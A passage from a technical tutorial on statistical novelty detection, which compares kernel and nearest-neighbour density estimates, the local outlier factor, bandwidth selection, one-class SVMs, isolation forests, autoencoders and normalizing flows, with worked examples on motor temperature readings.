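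The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps, and $u_i$ is the distance between $x$ and the normal state $x_i$, in units of $h$. The kernel $K$ is a curve with an area of 1 under it, here the standard normal density. The estimator assumes that the density changes little over distances much shorter than $h$, but it doesn't assume an overall shape.

Let $h$ be 0.5 degrees. The reading nearest to 7 is 10, which is 6 bandwidths away, where the standard normal density is $6.1\times10^{-9}$. The other readings add practically nothing, so

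$$\hat p(7)\approx\frac{6.1\times10^{-9}}{10\times0.5}=1.2\times10^{-9}.$$

With $h=5$, all ten readings lie between 0.6 and 2.2 bandwidths from 7. Their kernel values add up to 1.63, so $\hat p(7)=1.63/50=0.033$. For ε = 0.01, a reading of 7 degrees is therefore novel with the narrow bandwidth but not with the wide one, and the classification changes at a bandwidth of about 2.3.

Ten readings are too few to settle which verdict is right. The earlier 95% bound for an empty region allows the gap a probability of up to 26%, which is an average density of 0.027 over its 9.6 degrees, nearly three times ε. Even this limit is too low, because the technician noticed the gap only after seeing the data. The figure of $10^{-9}$ mainly reflects how quickly the tail of a normal curve falls.

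As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, every temperature not in the sample becomes novel, much as if novelty were defined as "never seen before". As the bandwidth grows, the bumps merge into one broad bell curve. With several sensors, the bumps can have different widths in different directions. Qiao (2017), in *Asymptotics and Optimal Bandwidth Selection for Nonparametric Estimation of Density Level Sets*, uses one bandwidth per sensor as a compromise between a single bandwidth for all sensors and a full bandwidth matrix, which also lets the bumps tilt.

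### Nearest neighbours

The bandwidth of 0.5 is wide compared with the idle readings, which are 0.1 apart, and narrow compared with the running ones, which are 2 apart. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) calls this uniform smoothing a disadvantage of kernel estimates and describes an alternative. Instead of fixing a volume and counting the states inside, the technician can fix the count $k$ and measure the volume needed to enclose that many states:

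$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k/n}{V_k(x)}.$$

Here $V_k(x)$ is the volume of the smallest ball centred on $x$ that contains $k$ normal states. For one sensor, this volume is twice the distance to the $k$-th nearest normal reading. With $k=2$, the calculation for the three new readings is as follows.

| New reading | Two nearest readings | Distance to the farther one | Estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 and 12 | 5 | 0.2/10 = 0.02 |
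| 1 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2/1.4 = 0.14 |
| 13 | 12 and 14 | 1 | 0.2/2 = 0.10 |

The density falls as the distance grows, so the distance can serve as the novelty score. *LUNAR* (2021) calls this method KNN. By this score, 7 is the most novel reading, followed by 13 and then 1.

The order changes with $k=6$ because each group has only five readings, so the ball around any reading must extend into both groups. The sixth-nearest reading is 6.9 degrees from 7, 9 degrees from 1 and 12.6 degrees from 13. The corresponding densities are 0.043, 0.033 and 0.024, so the empty gap is again rated the least novel of the three places.

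Nearest-neighbour density estimates fall slowly far from the data. A reading of 25 degrees is 9 degrees from its second-nearest reading, 16, so for $k=2$ its estimated density is $0.2/18=0.011$. This passes the threshold of 0.01, even though the reading is 7 degrees above anything on file. The estimate falls so slowly that the area under its curve is infinite, so it is not a true probability density. This slow decline can also help. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (2020) finds that in the tails a nearest-neighbour estimate has more bias than a kernel estimate but varies less from sample to sample. For distributions with heavy tails, a truncated nearest-neighbour estimate is more accurate than a kernel estimate.

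A small $k$ makes the estimate erratic, even in a large sample. The volume shrinks as the data accumulate, but it still depends on the chance positions of a few states. *Poisson limits for empirical point processes* analyses an estimate that uses only the nearest reading on each side. In large samples its average is correct, but its most likely value is a third of the true density and its variance is infinite. The estimate approaches the true density only if $k$ grows with $n$, but more slowly than $n$. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry, who proposed the estimator in 1965, suggested $k=\sqrt n$, according to *Model selection of stochastic simulation algorithm based on generalized divergence measures* (2014). For a month of pump readings, $k$ would be about 208.

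### The local outlier factor

Readings in the idle group span only 0.4 degrees, so a reading of 1, which is 0.6 degrees above the highest of them, stands out. Its second-nearest neighbour is 0.7 degrees away, but each running reading is between 2 and 4 degrees from its own second-nearest neighbour. Any cut-off on this distance that flags 1 would therefore also flag all five running readings if they occurred again as new ones with the same spacing.

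*LOF*, by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, describes the same problem with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100 and a single point just outside the tight one. Their solution, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around a state with the density around its neighbours.

Let $r_k(o)$ be the distance from a normal state $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from $x$ to $o$ is the ordinary distance, but never less than $r_k(o)$:

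$$\text{reach}_k(x,o)=\max\{r_k(o),\,|x-o|\}.$$

The minimum keeps small accidents of spacing from affecting the score. The local reachability density, $\text{lrd}_k(x)$, is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, a set written $N_k(x)$. LOF divides the neighbours' average density by that of $x$:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(x)}.$$

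Take $k=2$ and compute the neighbours' values from the ten original readings alone. For 1, the neighbours are 0.4 and 0.3, with reachability distances of 0.6 and 0.7, so the average is 0.65. Both neighbours have an average of 0.15 to their own neighbours. The ratio is

$$\text{LOF}_2(1)=\frac{0.65}{0.15}\approx4.3.$$

For 13, the neighbours are 12 and 14. They are only 1 degree away, but $r_2$ is 2 for both, so both reachability distances are 2 and the density is 1/2. The neighbours have densities of 1/3 and 1/2, with an average of 5/12, and

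$$\text{LOF}_2(13)=\frac{5/12}{1/2}\approx0.83.$$

The point 7 has a reachability distance of 4 to 10 and 5 to 12, an average of 4.5. The average for each of these neighbours is 3, so the LOF of 7 is 4.5/3 = 1.5.

LOF therefore ranks 1 as far more novel than 13, the opposite of the ranking by distance to the second neighbour. It even ranks 1 above the reading in the gap. This happens because LOF measures distance in units of local spacing. A reading of 30 degrees has the same LOF as 1, 4.3, because it is as far above the running group, relative to that group's spacing, as 1 is above the idle group.

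Breunig and colleagues prove that the LOF is close to 1 for states deep inside an evenly spaced cluster, however sparse the cluster is. A state in a sparse cluster can therefore be ε-novel and still have an LOF close to 1. LOF measures novelty relative to a state's surroundings because it compares the state's density with that of its neighbours. This comparison resembles Le Lan and Dinh's ratio $p(x)/b(x)$, with a local average of $p$ as the background $b$.

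The value of $k$ determines how large a group must be to count as a point's surroundings. In another example, Breunig and colleagues use clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the 10-point cluster are strong outliers for $k$ between 10 and 35, and those in the 35-point cluster become outliers from $k=45$. They recommend a $k$ of at least 10, since smaller values can produce high scores even in evenly spread data. They also suggest computing the LOF over a range of $k$ and keeping the maximum.

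With ten readings, $k=5$ is already too large. The idle group has only five readings, so the fifth neighbour of each is in the running group, and the minimum reachability distances rise to almost 10 degrees. The LOF at 1 degree falls from 4.3 to exactly 1.0. The LOF is also 1.0 at 13 degrees, and it is 0.91 at 7 degrees.

### Local scale in a true density

LOF's second ingredient, the local reachability density, is only loosely a density. Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel, in *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates*, show that it amounts to an estimate whose kernel is proportional to 1/distance, cut off near zero. The area under this kernel is infinite, and even if one truncates it, states in dense regions count for more than states in sparse ones. They propose first estimating the density with an ordinary kernel whose bandwidth depends on the distance to nearby states,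 then comparing it with the neighbours' densities. Their score is the number of standard deviations by which the density at $x$ falls below the neighbours' average, which is easier to interpret than a ratio.

Adapting the bandwidth is enough to reproduce LOF's ranking here, without comparing each point's density with its neighbours'. Each reading gets a bump whose bandwidth is the distance to its second-nearest neighbour, which is 0.1 or 0.2 degrees for the idle readings and 2 or 4 for the running ones. Each bump still has an area of 1, so their average is a true density. It is 0.003 at 1 degree, 0.009 at 7 and 0.054 at 13. The reading of 1 is 3 bandwidths from its nearest neighbour, the reading of 0.4, whereas 7 is less than 1 bandwidth from 10.

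The table collects the results. Higher densities mean less novelty, but a higher LOF means more.

| Method | 7 | 1 | 13 | Most novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian, density | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 1 |
| Kernel, $h=0.5$, density | $10^{-9}$ | 0.118 | 0.022 | 7 |
| Kernel, $h=5$, density | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 7 |
| Neighbours, $k=2$, density | 0.020 | 0.143 | 0.100 | 7 |
| Neighbours, $k=6$, density | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 13 |
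| Kernel with local bandwidths, density | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 1 |
| LOF, $k=2$ | 1.5 | 4.3 | 0.83 | 1 |
| LOF, $k=5$ | 0.91 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 and 13 |

Each of the three readings is the most novel by at least one method. The bandwidth, $k$ and the model family all affect how wide an empty region must be to count as a gap. With a bandwidth of 0.5, 3 degrees without data count as a gap, while a bandwidth of 5 spreads the density from nearby readings across them.

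Knowledge of the motor can help to choose this scale. A motor warming up from idle to running must pass through 7 degrees, so a technician may suspect that none of the ten readings was taken during this brief phase. A reading of 1 degree from an idle motor is harder to explain that way.

### Choosing the bandwidth from the data

The technician can't choose a bandwidth by maximising the likelihood of the readings used to build the estimate. As $h$ shrinks, the bump on each reading becomes taller without limit, so the best bandwidth would always be zero. Held-out likelihood avoids this by testing the estimate on readings that played no part in it. With few data, each reading can take a turn. The leave-one-out score of a bandwidth is

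$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\hat p_{-i}(x_i),$$

where $\hat p_{-i}$ is the estimate built without $x_i$.

For the ten readings, this score is −55.7 with $h=0.5$, −30.4 with $h=1.55$, which is about the best bandwidth, and −34.4 with $h=5$. The narrow bandwidth does badly because the running readings are 4 bandwidths apart, so without the reading of 12, for example, the estimated density at 12 is only 0.00006. The same procedure can choose the number of bells in a mixture.

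When readings are taken a minute apart, leaving out one reading keeps its near-identical neighbours in the sample. This favours bandwidths that are too narrow, so it is better to hold out whole days. Rounding can cause a similar failure, because the leave-one-out score is again highest at a bandwidth of zero if every reading has an exact duplicate.

Rules of thumb need less computation. The best bandwidth balances blur against chance variation, and the amount of blur depends on the curvature of the unknown density. A common rule, which the statistician Bernard Silverman popularised, uses the curvature of a bell curve with the sample's standard deviation $s$:

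$$h=1.06\,s\,n^{-1/5}.$$

For the ten readings, $h=1.06\times7.57\times0.63\approx5.1$. The rule treats the data as one broad bell curve, although most of the spread comes from the distance between two groups. This rule and held-out likelihood are both respectable ways to choose the bandwidth, but they lead to different classifications of 7 degrees at ε = 0.01. The rule gives a density of about 0.033 there, which makes 7 degrees ordinary, while held-out likelihood gives about 0.004, which makes it novel.

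Held-out likelihood is better justified here because it doesn't assume a single bell curve, but it gives only indirect evidence about the gap, since none of the ten readings lies near 7 to test the estimate there. The bandwidth it selects is also a compromise, because the running group needs one 20 times as wide as the idle group does. Ruff and colleagues show the same problem in two dimensions, where a kernel estimate with a single bandwidth tends to fit data shaped like a large and a small crescent moon too loosely.

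### The best bandwidth for the level set

The bandwidth that gives the most accurate density overall may not classify states as novel or not most accurately, since only errors near the threshold are likely to change a classification. Qiao gives an example of two approximations to the same density, where the one that is closer overall has the worse level set at a threshold of 0.2.

*Asymptotics and optimal bandwidth selection for highest density region estimation* (Samworth and Wand, 2010) gives an example with samples of 1,000 states. Two thirds of the probability follows a standard normal distribution, and the rest forms a spike a tenth as wide at the same centre. Estimating the whole density accurately requires a narrow bandwidth to reproduce the spike. The level set doesn't depend on the spike's exact shape, so a considerably wider bandwidth locates the level set better because it reduces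 chance variation.

Qiao derives a formula for the error that matters. If each misclassified state counts in proportion to $|p(x)-\varepsilon|$, then for one sensor and a large sample the expected error is approximately

$$\frac12\sum_{b}\frac{E\big[(\hat p(b)-p(b))^2\big]}{|p'(b)|},$$

where the sum runs over the boundary points $b$. Errors elsewhere drop out, and errors at the boundary matter more where the density crosses the threshold at a shallow slope.

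For 43,200 independent motor temperature readings from a standard normal distribution, the best bandwidth for the whole density is about 0.125 degrees. The best bandwidth for a level set depends on the threshold. Minimising this formula gives 0.106 degrees at ε = 0.05 and 0.186 degrees at ε = 0.2. The density is much less curved where it crosses the higher threshold, so a wide bump blurs it less there.

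Fixing the false alarm rate α instead of ε means the threshold must also be estimated from the data. Doss and Weng (2018), in *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimators of multivariate level sets*, derive separate approximations for the two cases with two or more sensors. For a fixed ε, they need the density to be smooth only near the boundary. For a fixed α, they also need smoothness further away, because an error there changes the estimated probability of the level set, which moves the threshold.

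These refinements have been hard to turn into better results. *A comparative simulation study of data-driven methods for estimating density level sets* (Saavedra-Nieves, González-Manteiga and Rodríguez-Casal, 2014) tested two general methods of choosing the bandwidth against two designed for level sets, using 1,000 samples of 1,600 states from each of 18 one-dimensional densities. The specialised methods were Samworth and Wand's and one by Baíllo and Cuevas that brings the leave-one-out false alarm rate close to its target. The general methods did best overall when the level set left out 20% or 50% of the probability. When it left out 80%, the specialised methods were competitive only for simple shapes.

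One likely reason is that Samworth and Wand's method needs the slope and curvature of the density at boundary points whose locations are unknown, and slope and curvature are harder to estimate from a sample than the density itself. The simulations also did not cover the small false alarm rates of a practical monitor. At α = 1%, only about 16 of 1,600 states would lie outside the level set, so the curvature at its boundary would be even harder to estimate.

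## Methods that find the boundary without estimating the density

A monitor that only raises alarms needs a boundary between the states it flags and those it accepts, or at most a ranking, rather than the density at every state. Ruff and colleagues quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice that, with limited data, "one should avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Estimating the density is the more general problem here, because a density determines the level sets for every threshold and the technician will use only one of them.

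But a density, unlike a boundary alone, lets the technician lower ε without refitting if false alarms are too frequent, and inspect the day's most novel alarms first. Most boundary methods also produce a number for each state, such as its distance from the boundary, but Ruff and colleagues warn that this number may not rank ordinary states faithfully.

Vapnik's principle also doesn't imply that direct methods need less data. A density estimate used to find the boundary needs to be accurate only near the threshold, and Menon and Williamson note that targeting a single level set does not by itself avoid the curse of dimensionality. So whether a direct method is better depends on its assumptions and on what it would estimate with unlimited data.

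### The smallest enclosing ball

Support vector data description, which Tax and Duin published in 2004, draws a ball around the normal states and flags whatever lies outside. A ball that must contain every normal state would be at the mercy of one stray reading, so the method lets some states lie outside at a price. It chooses the centre $c$ and radius $R$ that minimise

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\;\|x_i-c\|^2-R^2\}.$$

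The first term keeps the ball small. Ruff and colleagues derive it by assuming that novel states are spread evenly. The sum penalizes each normal state outside the ball by its squared distance beyond the boundary.

The user chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, which limits the fraction of training states left outside. Suppose $k$ states lie outside and we increase $R^2$ by a tiny amount δ. The first term rises by δ and the sum falls by $k\delta/(\nu n)$, so the increase lowers the objective whenever $k>\nu n$. So at most a fraction ν of the training states lies outside at the best radius. The same argument for a tiny decrease shows that at least a fraction ν lies outside or exactly on the boundary.

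The previous section used ten motor temperatures, five between 0 and 0.4 degrees and five between 10 and 18. With ν = 0.25, the best ball is the interval between the readings 0.1 and 16, centred at 8.05. It leaves out the readings of 0 and 18, which are 20% of the sample. The method therefore flags 0 degrees, which belongs to the tight idle group, and accepts 7 degrees, which is well inside the gap between the two groups.

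More data would not help. At the best radius, the objective equals the average squared distance from the centre to the farthest fraction ν of the states, so with unlimited data the method finds the ball that minimises this average. That ball is a level set of the density when the density depends only on the distance from a centre and decreases as that distance grows, as in a round Gaussian, but not for a motor that is either idle or running.

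### The one-class support vector machine

A ball becomes far more flexible if the states move to another space first. A kernel such as

$$k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2h^2}$$

measures the similarity of two states, from 1 for identical states to almost 0 for distant ones. Each state $x$ corresponds to a point $\varphi(x)$ in a space of very many dimensions, arranged so that the inner product of $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(y)$ is $k(x,y)$. Nobody has to compute these points, because the method uses only their inner products. A ball in the new space can correspond to several separate regions in the old one.

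The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, uses a plane instead of a ball. It looks for the plane that separates the normal states from the origin by the widest margin, by choosing a direction $w$ and an offset $t$ to minimise

$$\frac12\|w\|^2-t+\frac1{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\;t-\langle w,\varphi(x_i)\rangle\}.$$

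For this kernel, the plane and the ball give the same detector. Every state has similarity 1 to itself, so all the points $\varphi(x)$ lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and a plane and a ball both cut a cap from that sphere.

In the original space, the solution is a weighted sum of bumps, and the method accepts a state if the sum is at least $t$:

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,k(x_i,x),\qquad 0\le a_i\le\frac1{\nu n},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n a_i=1.$$

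With ν = 1, every weight is $1/n$, and $g$ is the kernel density estimate apart from a constant factor. With a smaller ν, states well inside the boundary get a weight of zero, so the boundary may depend on only a small part of the sample. This helps if the sample is lopsided. If the technician's file contains too many night-time readings, the density estimate for the morning peak will fall in proportion, but a boundary around both groups might hardly move. Ruff and colleagues list robustness to such sampling errors among the strengths of one-class methods.

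The kernel still has a bandwidth, and ν does not protect against a bad choice of it. For the ten temperatures with $h=0.5$ and ν = 0.1, the method gives a weight of about 0.16 to each of the five running readings, 0.09 to each of 0 and 0.4, and zero to the other three. No training reading lies outside the boundary, so the limit of 10% holds. But the accepted region is the interval from 0 to 0.4 and practically isolated points at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. A new reading of 12.1 raises an alarm, although if the motor runs half the time, with its running temperatures spread over these 8 degrees or so, the density there is about 0.06, well above a threshold of 0.01. The limit set by ν applies to the training states, and with few of them it is a poor guide to how many new ones will be rejected.

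As the sample grows, the share of fresh states outside does approach ν. Whether the accepted region also approaches the smallest one with that probability remained open until Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, answered it. They wrote the objective with a fixed penalty λ in place of ν and let the bandwidth shrink at a suitable rate as data accumulate. In the limit, the method minimises

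$$\int \Big(p(x)\max\{0,\,1-f(x)\}+\lambda f(x)^2\Big)\,dx$$

over all functions $f$. We can solve this separately at each state. As long as $f$ is below 1, raising it slightly changes the integrand at the rate $2\lambda f-p$, so the best value is $p/2\lambda$. Above 1 there is nothing more to gain and the penalty keeps growing. The solution is therefore

$$f(x)=\min\Big\{\frac{p(x)}{2\lambda},\,1\Big\},$$

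the density cut off at $2\lambda$.

If temperatures are standard normal and $2\lambda$ is 0.05 per degree, every temperature within 2.04 degrees of the usual value scores 1, one 2.5 degrees away scores 0.35, and one 3 degrees away scores 0.09. The method recovers the level set for any threshold below $2\lambda$, so the technician can later lower the threshold but not raise it. This partly answers the complaint that a boundary method fixes the threshold permanently. However, the result requires the bandwidth to shrink as the sample grows, because a fixed bandwidth blurs the density however large the sample is.

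Menon and Williamson design their method to give a similar score. Minimising $\tfrac12\int f^2\,d\mu-E[f(X)]$ estimates the whole density $p$, because this quantity equals half the integrated squared difference between $f$ and $p$, up to a constant. They replace $f$ with $\min\{f,\varepsilon\}$, so their method needs accurate values only for the anomalous states.

### Classification against a background sample

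A third approach turns the problem into ordinary classification. The technician labels the recorded states "normal", generates artificial states at random over the sensors' range, labels those "background", and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Engineers had already used this method as a heuristic when Steinwart and colleagues showed that it finds the level set if the two kinds of error have the right weights.

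Let the background states follow the reference measure μ, scaled so that the whole range has volume 1, and measure the density $p$ relative to it. Give weight $w_1$ to the error of flagging a normal state and $w_2$ to the error of accepting a background state. A classifier that accepts the set $C$ has the weighted error

$$w_1\,\big(1-P(C)\big)+w_2\,\mu(C).$$

Each state contributes $w_1p(x)$ per unit of volume if the classifier flags it and $w_2$ if the classifier accepts it. Accepting is cheaper exactly when $p(x)>w_2/w_1$. To get the level set at ε, the ratio of the weights must be ε, and weights that also add up to 1 are

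$$w_1=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad w_2=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Inserting these weights turns the error into

$$\frac{1-\big(P(C)-\varepsilon\,\mu(C)\big)}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The bracketed expression contains the excess mass, so the classifier with the lowest error accepts the set with the largest excess mass.

Suppose the background temperatures are spread evenly from −10 to 10 degrees. Their density is 1/20 per degree, so a threshold of 0.05 per degree is 1 relative to the background, and both errors should be weighted by one half. For a threshold of 0.01 per degree, the relative threshold is 0.2 and the weights are 0.83 and 0.17.

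These weights apply to the average errors within each group. If the software counts mistakes instead, the group sizes act as weights. With equal numbers of normal and background states, the threshold is again 0.05 per degree, but with 30 times as many background states it rises to 1.5 per degree. This is above the peak of the standard normal density, so the best classifier flags every state.

The technician can also use this approach to compare detectors when no faults are known. They can estimate the error of any detector by estimating $1-P(C)$ from held-out normal readings and $\mu(C)$ from fresh background states. Steinwart and colleagues used this to compare their support vector machine classifier with a one-class support vector machine, a single Gaussian and a Gaussian mixture. On artificial ten-dimensional data built to be roughly Gaussian, the Gaussian models did best, as expected.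 The one-class machine was clearly the worst of the four at low thresholds.

A more realistic test used 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer, summarised as 12 numbers for each of 11,664 hours. The classifier and the Gaussian mixture had nearly identical errors at almost every threshold, and both did much better than the other two methods. According to the paper, the comparison may be unfair to the one-class machine because that method doesn't use a background measure.

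These results give Vapnik's principle only mixed support. A kernel density estimate did so much worse than the other methods in every experiment that Steinwart and colleagues left it out of their charts. But the Gaussian mixture, which also models the full density, did about as well as or better than the methods that don't estimate the density. Performance seems to have depended on whether the model's shape suited the data.

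With unlimited data and suitable settings, the classifier finds the level set at ε for any density, provided that the set of states with density exactly ε has zero volume. The guarantee covers only the range where background states fall. If the background states stop at 10 degrees, neither group contains a reading of 15, so training doesn't determine how the classifier labels it. The classifier may well accept 15 degrees, even though the density there is practically zero.

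In many dimensions, almost the whole range is like this. In *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to separate normal network traffic from uniformly distributed synthetic states. One dataset had 53,875 normal training records of 119 numbers each. A region that spans half the range in each of 119 dimensions takes up about $10^{-36}$ of the volume, so it would almost certainly contain none of 53,875 synthetic states. A classifier can then separate the two groups with a very loose boundary, and we can't tell from the synthetic states that it is too loose.

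Zhou and colleagues proved that their network nevertheless approaches the level set as the numbers of normal and synthetic states grow. The guaranteed rate depends on the smaller group, so they recommend at least as many synthetic states as normal ones. For a density with smoothness 2 that crosses the threshold at a nonzero slope, their bound on the misclassified volume shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(d+6)}$. With $d=119$, halving the bound takes about $6\times10^{18}$ times as much data. Accuracy on this dataset levelled off as the training set grew, both against synthetic states and against real denial-of-service attacks, so the network does better than the bound guarantees. However, these attacks flood a computer with traffic, which leaves obvious traces in the recorded numbers.

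### Isolation forests

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced isolation forests in 2008, on the idea that a few random cuts are enough to separate an unusual state from the rest. Building one tree takes these steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of the normal states, typically 256.
2. Pick a sensor at random, and a cut at random between the lowest and highest values of that sensor in the sample.
3. Divide the sample at the cut, then repeat the second step within each part until every state is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.

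To score a new state $x$, the method follows the cuts down each tree until it reaches a leaf. The score depends on the number of cuts along this path, $L(x)$, averaged over about a hundred trees. A lower average means a more novel state. The method is fast because it computes no distances or densities.

For the ten motor temperatures, using all ten in every tree and no limit on depth, the averages can be worked out exactly.

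| Temperature (degrees) | Average number of cuts |
|---|---|
| 18, and anything above it | 2.65 |
| 7 | 3.29 |
| 0, and anything below it | 3.59 |
| 1 | 3.61 |
| 13 | 3.71 |
| 0.2 | 4.53 |

The forest gives 7 a higher novelty score than 1 or 13, as does a kernel estimate with a narrow bandwidth. But cuts fall only between the lowest and highest readings, so every temperature beyond an extreme reading gets the same score as that reading. A motor at 2,500 degrees gets the same score as one at 18, and a motor 50 degrees colder than the room gets a lower score than one at 7.

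Extra data allow more trees and more varied samples, but each tree is still built from only 256 states. The score therefore converges to the average number of cuts needed to isolate $x$ in a random sample of that size from $p$, which isn't determined by the density at $x$ alone. For example, among 256 evenly spaced temperatures, the lowest takes 6.1 cuts on average to isolate and a middle one takes 10.9, because the middle one has to be separated from neighbours on both sides. The density is the same at both, yet the forest ranks the edges of the range as more novel. This may be useful to a technician, since unfamiliar temperatures begin at the edge, but the regions an isolation forest accepts are generally neither level sets nor the support, the region where the density is above zero.

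### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses a state $x$ to a short code and a decoder that turns the code back into a state $\hat x$. Training minimises the average squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ over the normal states, and the same error is then used as the novelty score. The network is expected to learn the regularities of normal states, such as vibration rising with temperature, and to give larger errors on states that break them. The code must be short because a network with enough room could copy its input unchanged, and the error would be zero for every state, novel or not.

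Principal component analysis is the simplest case, with a linear encoder and decoder. Take two sensors, temperature and vibration, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, with a correlation of 0.9 and a joint Gaussian distribution. Compressed to a single number, a state keeps its position along the diagonal on which the two readings are equal, and loses its distance from that diagonal. The reconstruction error is the squared distance,

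$$\|x-\hat x\|^2=\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}.$$

Suppose the motor overheats and shakes so badly that both readings are 10 standard deviations above their means. The density there is about $10^{-23}$ times its peak value, but the reconstruction error is zero because the state lies exactly on the diagonal. If temperature is instead half a standard deviation above its mean and vibration half a standard deviation below its mean, the error is 0.5. This second state therefore gets a higher novelty score than the first, even though about 8% of normal states are at least as improbable as the second.

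The Gaussian density shows what is missing. Write $a$ for the position along the diagonal and $b$ for the distance from it. The variance of $a$ is 1.9 and that of $b$ is 0.1, so

$$-\log p(x)=\frac{a^2}{2\times1.9}+\frac{b^2}{2\times0.1}+\text{constant}.$$

The reconstruction error is only $b^2$. With unlimited data, the method therefore finds the line closest to the normal states on average and scores new states by their distance from it. The states with low scores form an infinite strip along the line, which is neither a level set of the density nor its support.

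A nonlinear autoencoder replaces the line with a curve or curved surface, within the limits of what the network can represent. Ruff and colleagues note that this surface may pass through or near anomalies, which the network then reconstructs well. The training data do not constrain the surface beyond the normal states, so its path there depends on the network's design.

Clustering is reconstruction with a finite set of codes. The *k*-means method replaces each state with the nearest of $k$ centres and scores it by the squared distance between them. With $k = 2$, the centres for the ten temperatures are 0.2 and 14. A new reading of 1 scores 0.64, so it ranks as less novel than the recorded readings of 10 and 18, which each score 16. The score ignores how tightly the states gather around each centre, whereas the local outlier factor takes this into account and therefore gave 1 degree a high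 score.

Some methods therefore use the autoencoder only to compress the states and then apply an ordinary detector to the codes. That would catch the wrecked motor, whose code is more than 10 standard deviations from its mean, but it would miss a state that has an ordinary code but lies far from the diagonal. For the two sensors, the squared Mahalanobis distance, $a^2/1.9 + b^2/0.1$, catches both.

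## Neural density models for images and other large states

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a state with 3,072 readings, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In that many dimensions, halving the error of a kernel estimate takes about $10^{463}$ times as much data if the density has smoothness 2. Neural density models learn from tens of thousands of images because they are designed with strong assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels depend on each other in much the same way all over a picture. These assumptions also determine the density a model gives to images unlike its training data, and in some well-known cases the resulting novelty scores are far worse than guessing.

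### How a normalizing flow computes a density

A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns states into noise through an invertible function $f$. Training pushes the normal states towards a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the state has. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any state:

$$\log\hat p(x)=\log N(f(x);0,I)+\log|J_f(x)|.$$

The first term is the log density of the noise that $x$ turns into, and the second accounts for how much $f$ stretches volume around $x$. Training maximises the average of $\log\hat p(x)$ over the normal states. Papers on these models usually call $\hat p(x)$ the likelihood of $x$.

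For 3,072 readings, $J_f$ is the determinant of a matrix with over nine million entries, which is too slow to compute for every image at every training step. Many flows therefore consist of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the state into two halves, keeps $x_a$ as it is, and rescales and shifts $x_b$ by amounts that depend on $x_a$:

$$z_a=x_a,\qquad z_b=e^{s(x_a)}\,x_b+t(x_a).$$

The functions $s$ and $t$ can be neural networks of any complexity, because undoing the layer doesn't require inverting them. The layer leaves $x_a$ unchanged, so one can recompute the shift and the scale from it, then subtract the shift and divide by the scale. Shifting doesn't change volume, so the log of the volume factor is the sum of the entries of $s(x_a)$. The next layer swaps the roles of the halves.

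One layer is enough for the earlier pair of sensors, temperature and vibration with a correlation of 0.9. It keeps the temperature $x_1$ and replaces the vibration $x_2$ with $2.29x_2-2.06x_1$, the part that temperature doesn't predict, measured in standard deviations. If both readings are 2 standard deviations above their means, the layer outputs noise values of 2 and 0.46, where the standard normal density is 0.019. Multiplying by 2.29, the factor by which the layer stretches $x_2$, gives 0.044, which is the correct Gaussian density. With a neural network in place of $2.06x_1$, the layer could follow a curved relationship.

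NICE, an early flow, has the same volume factor for every state, while in its successors RealNVP and Glow the factor can vary from state to state. Continuous flows move each state gradually along a learned velocity field and add up the change in volume along the path.

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and the product of these predictions is an exact probability for the image. A variational autoencoder gives the density of an image for each possible short code. Averaging over all codes to get the overall density takes too much computation, so the model gives only a lower bound. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its training loss also gives a lower bound on the log density. Järve and colleagues show how to convert one kind of diffusion model into a continuous flow, which gives the density itself, up to the accuracy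 of the numerical integration.

### The reversal on house numbers

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs of objects and animals in ten categories, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to SVHN than to CIFAR-10 itself. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021) notes that the failure affected flows, variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs.

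Kim and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on this pair, so the house number had the higher density in about 94% of comparisons. *SCOPED* lists the same value for a different score, a likelihood ratio computed with Glow, so one of the two papers may have mislabelled it. But plain densities from newer models do about as badly. *SCOPED* gives 0.091 for a diffusion model, and Bomatter, Geary and Gouk measured 0.105 for a continuous flow in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026).

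Swapping the two collections removes the problem. Bomatter and colleagues found that a flow trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.980. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that a flow trained on pictures of clothing also assigns higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing.

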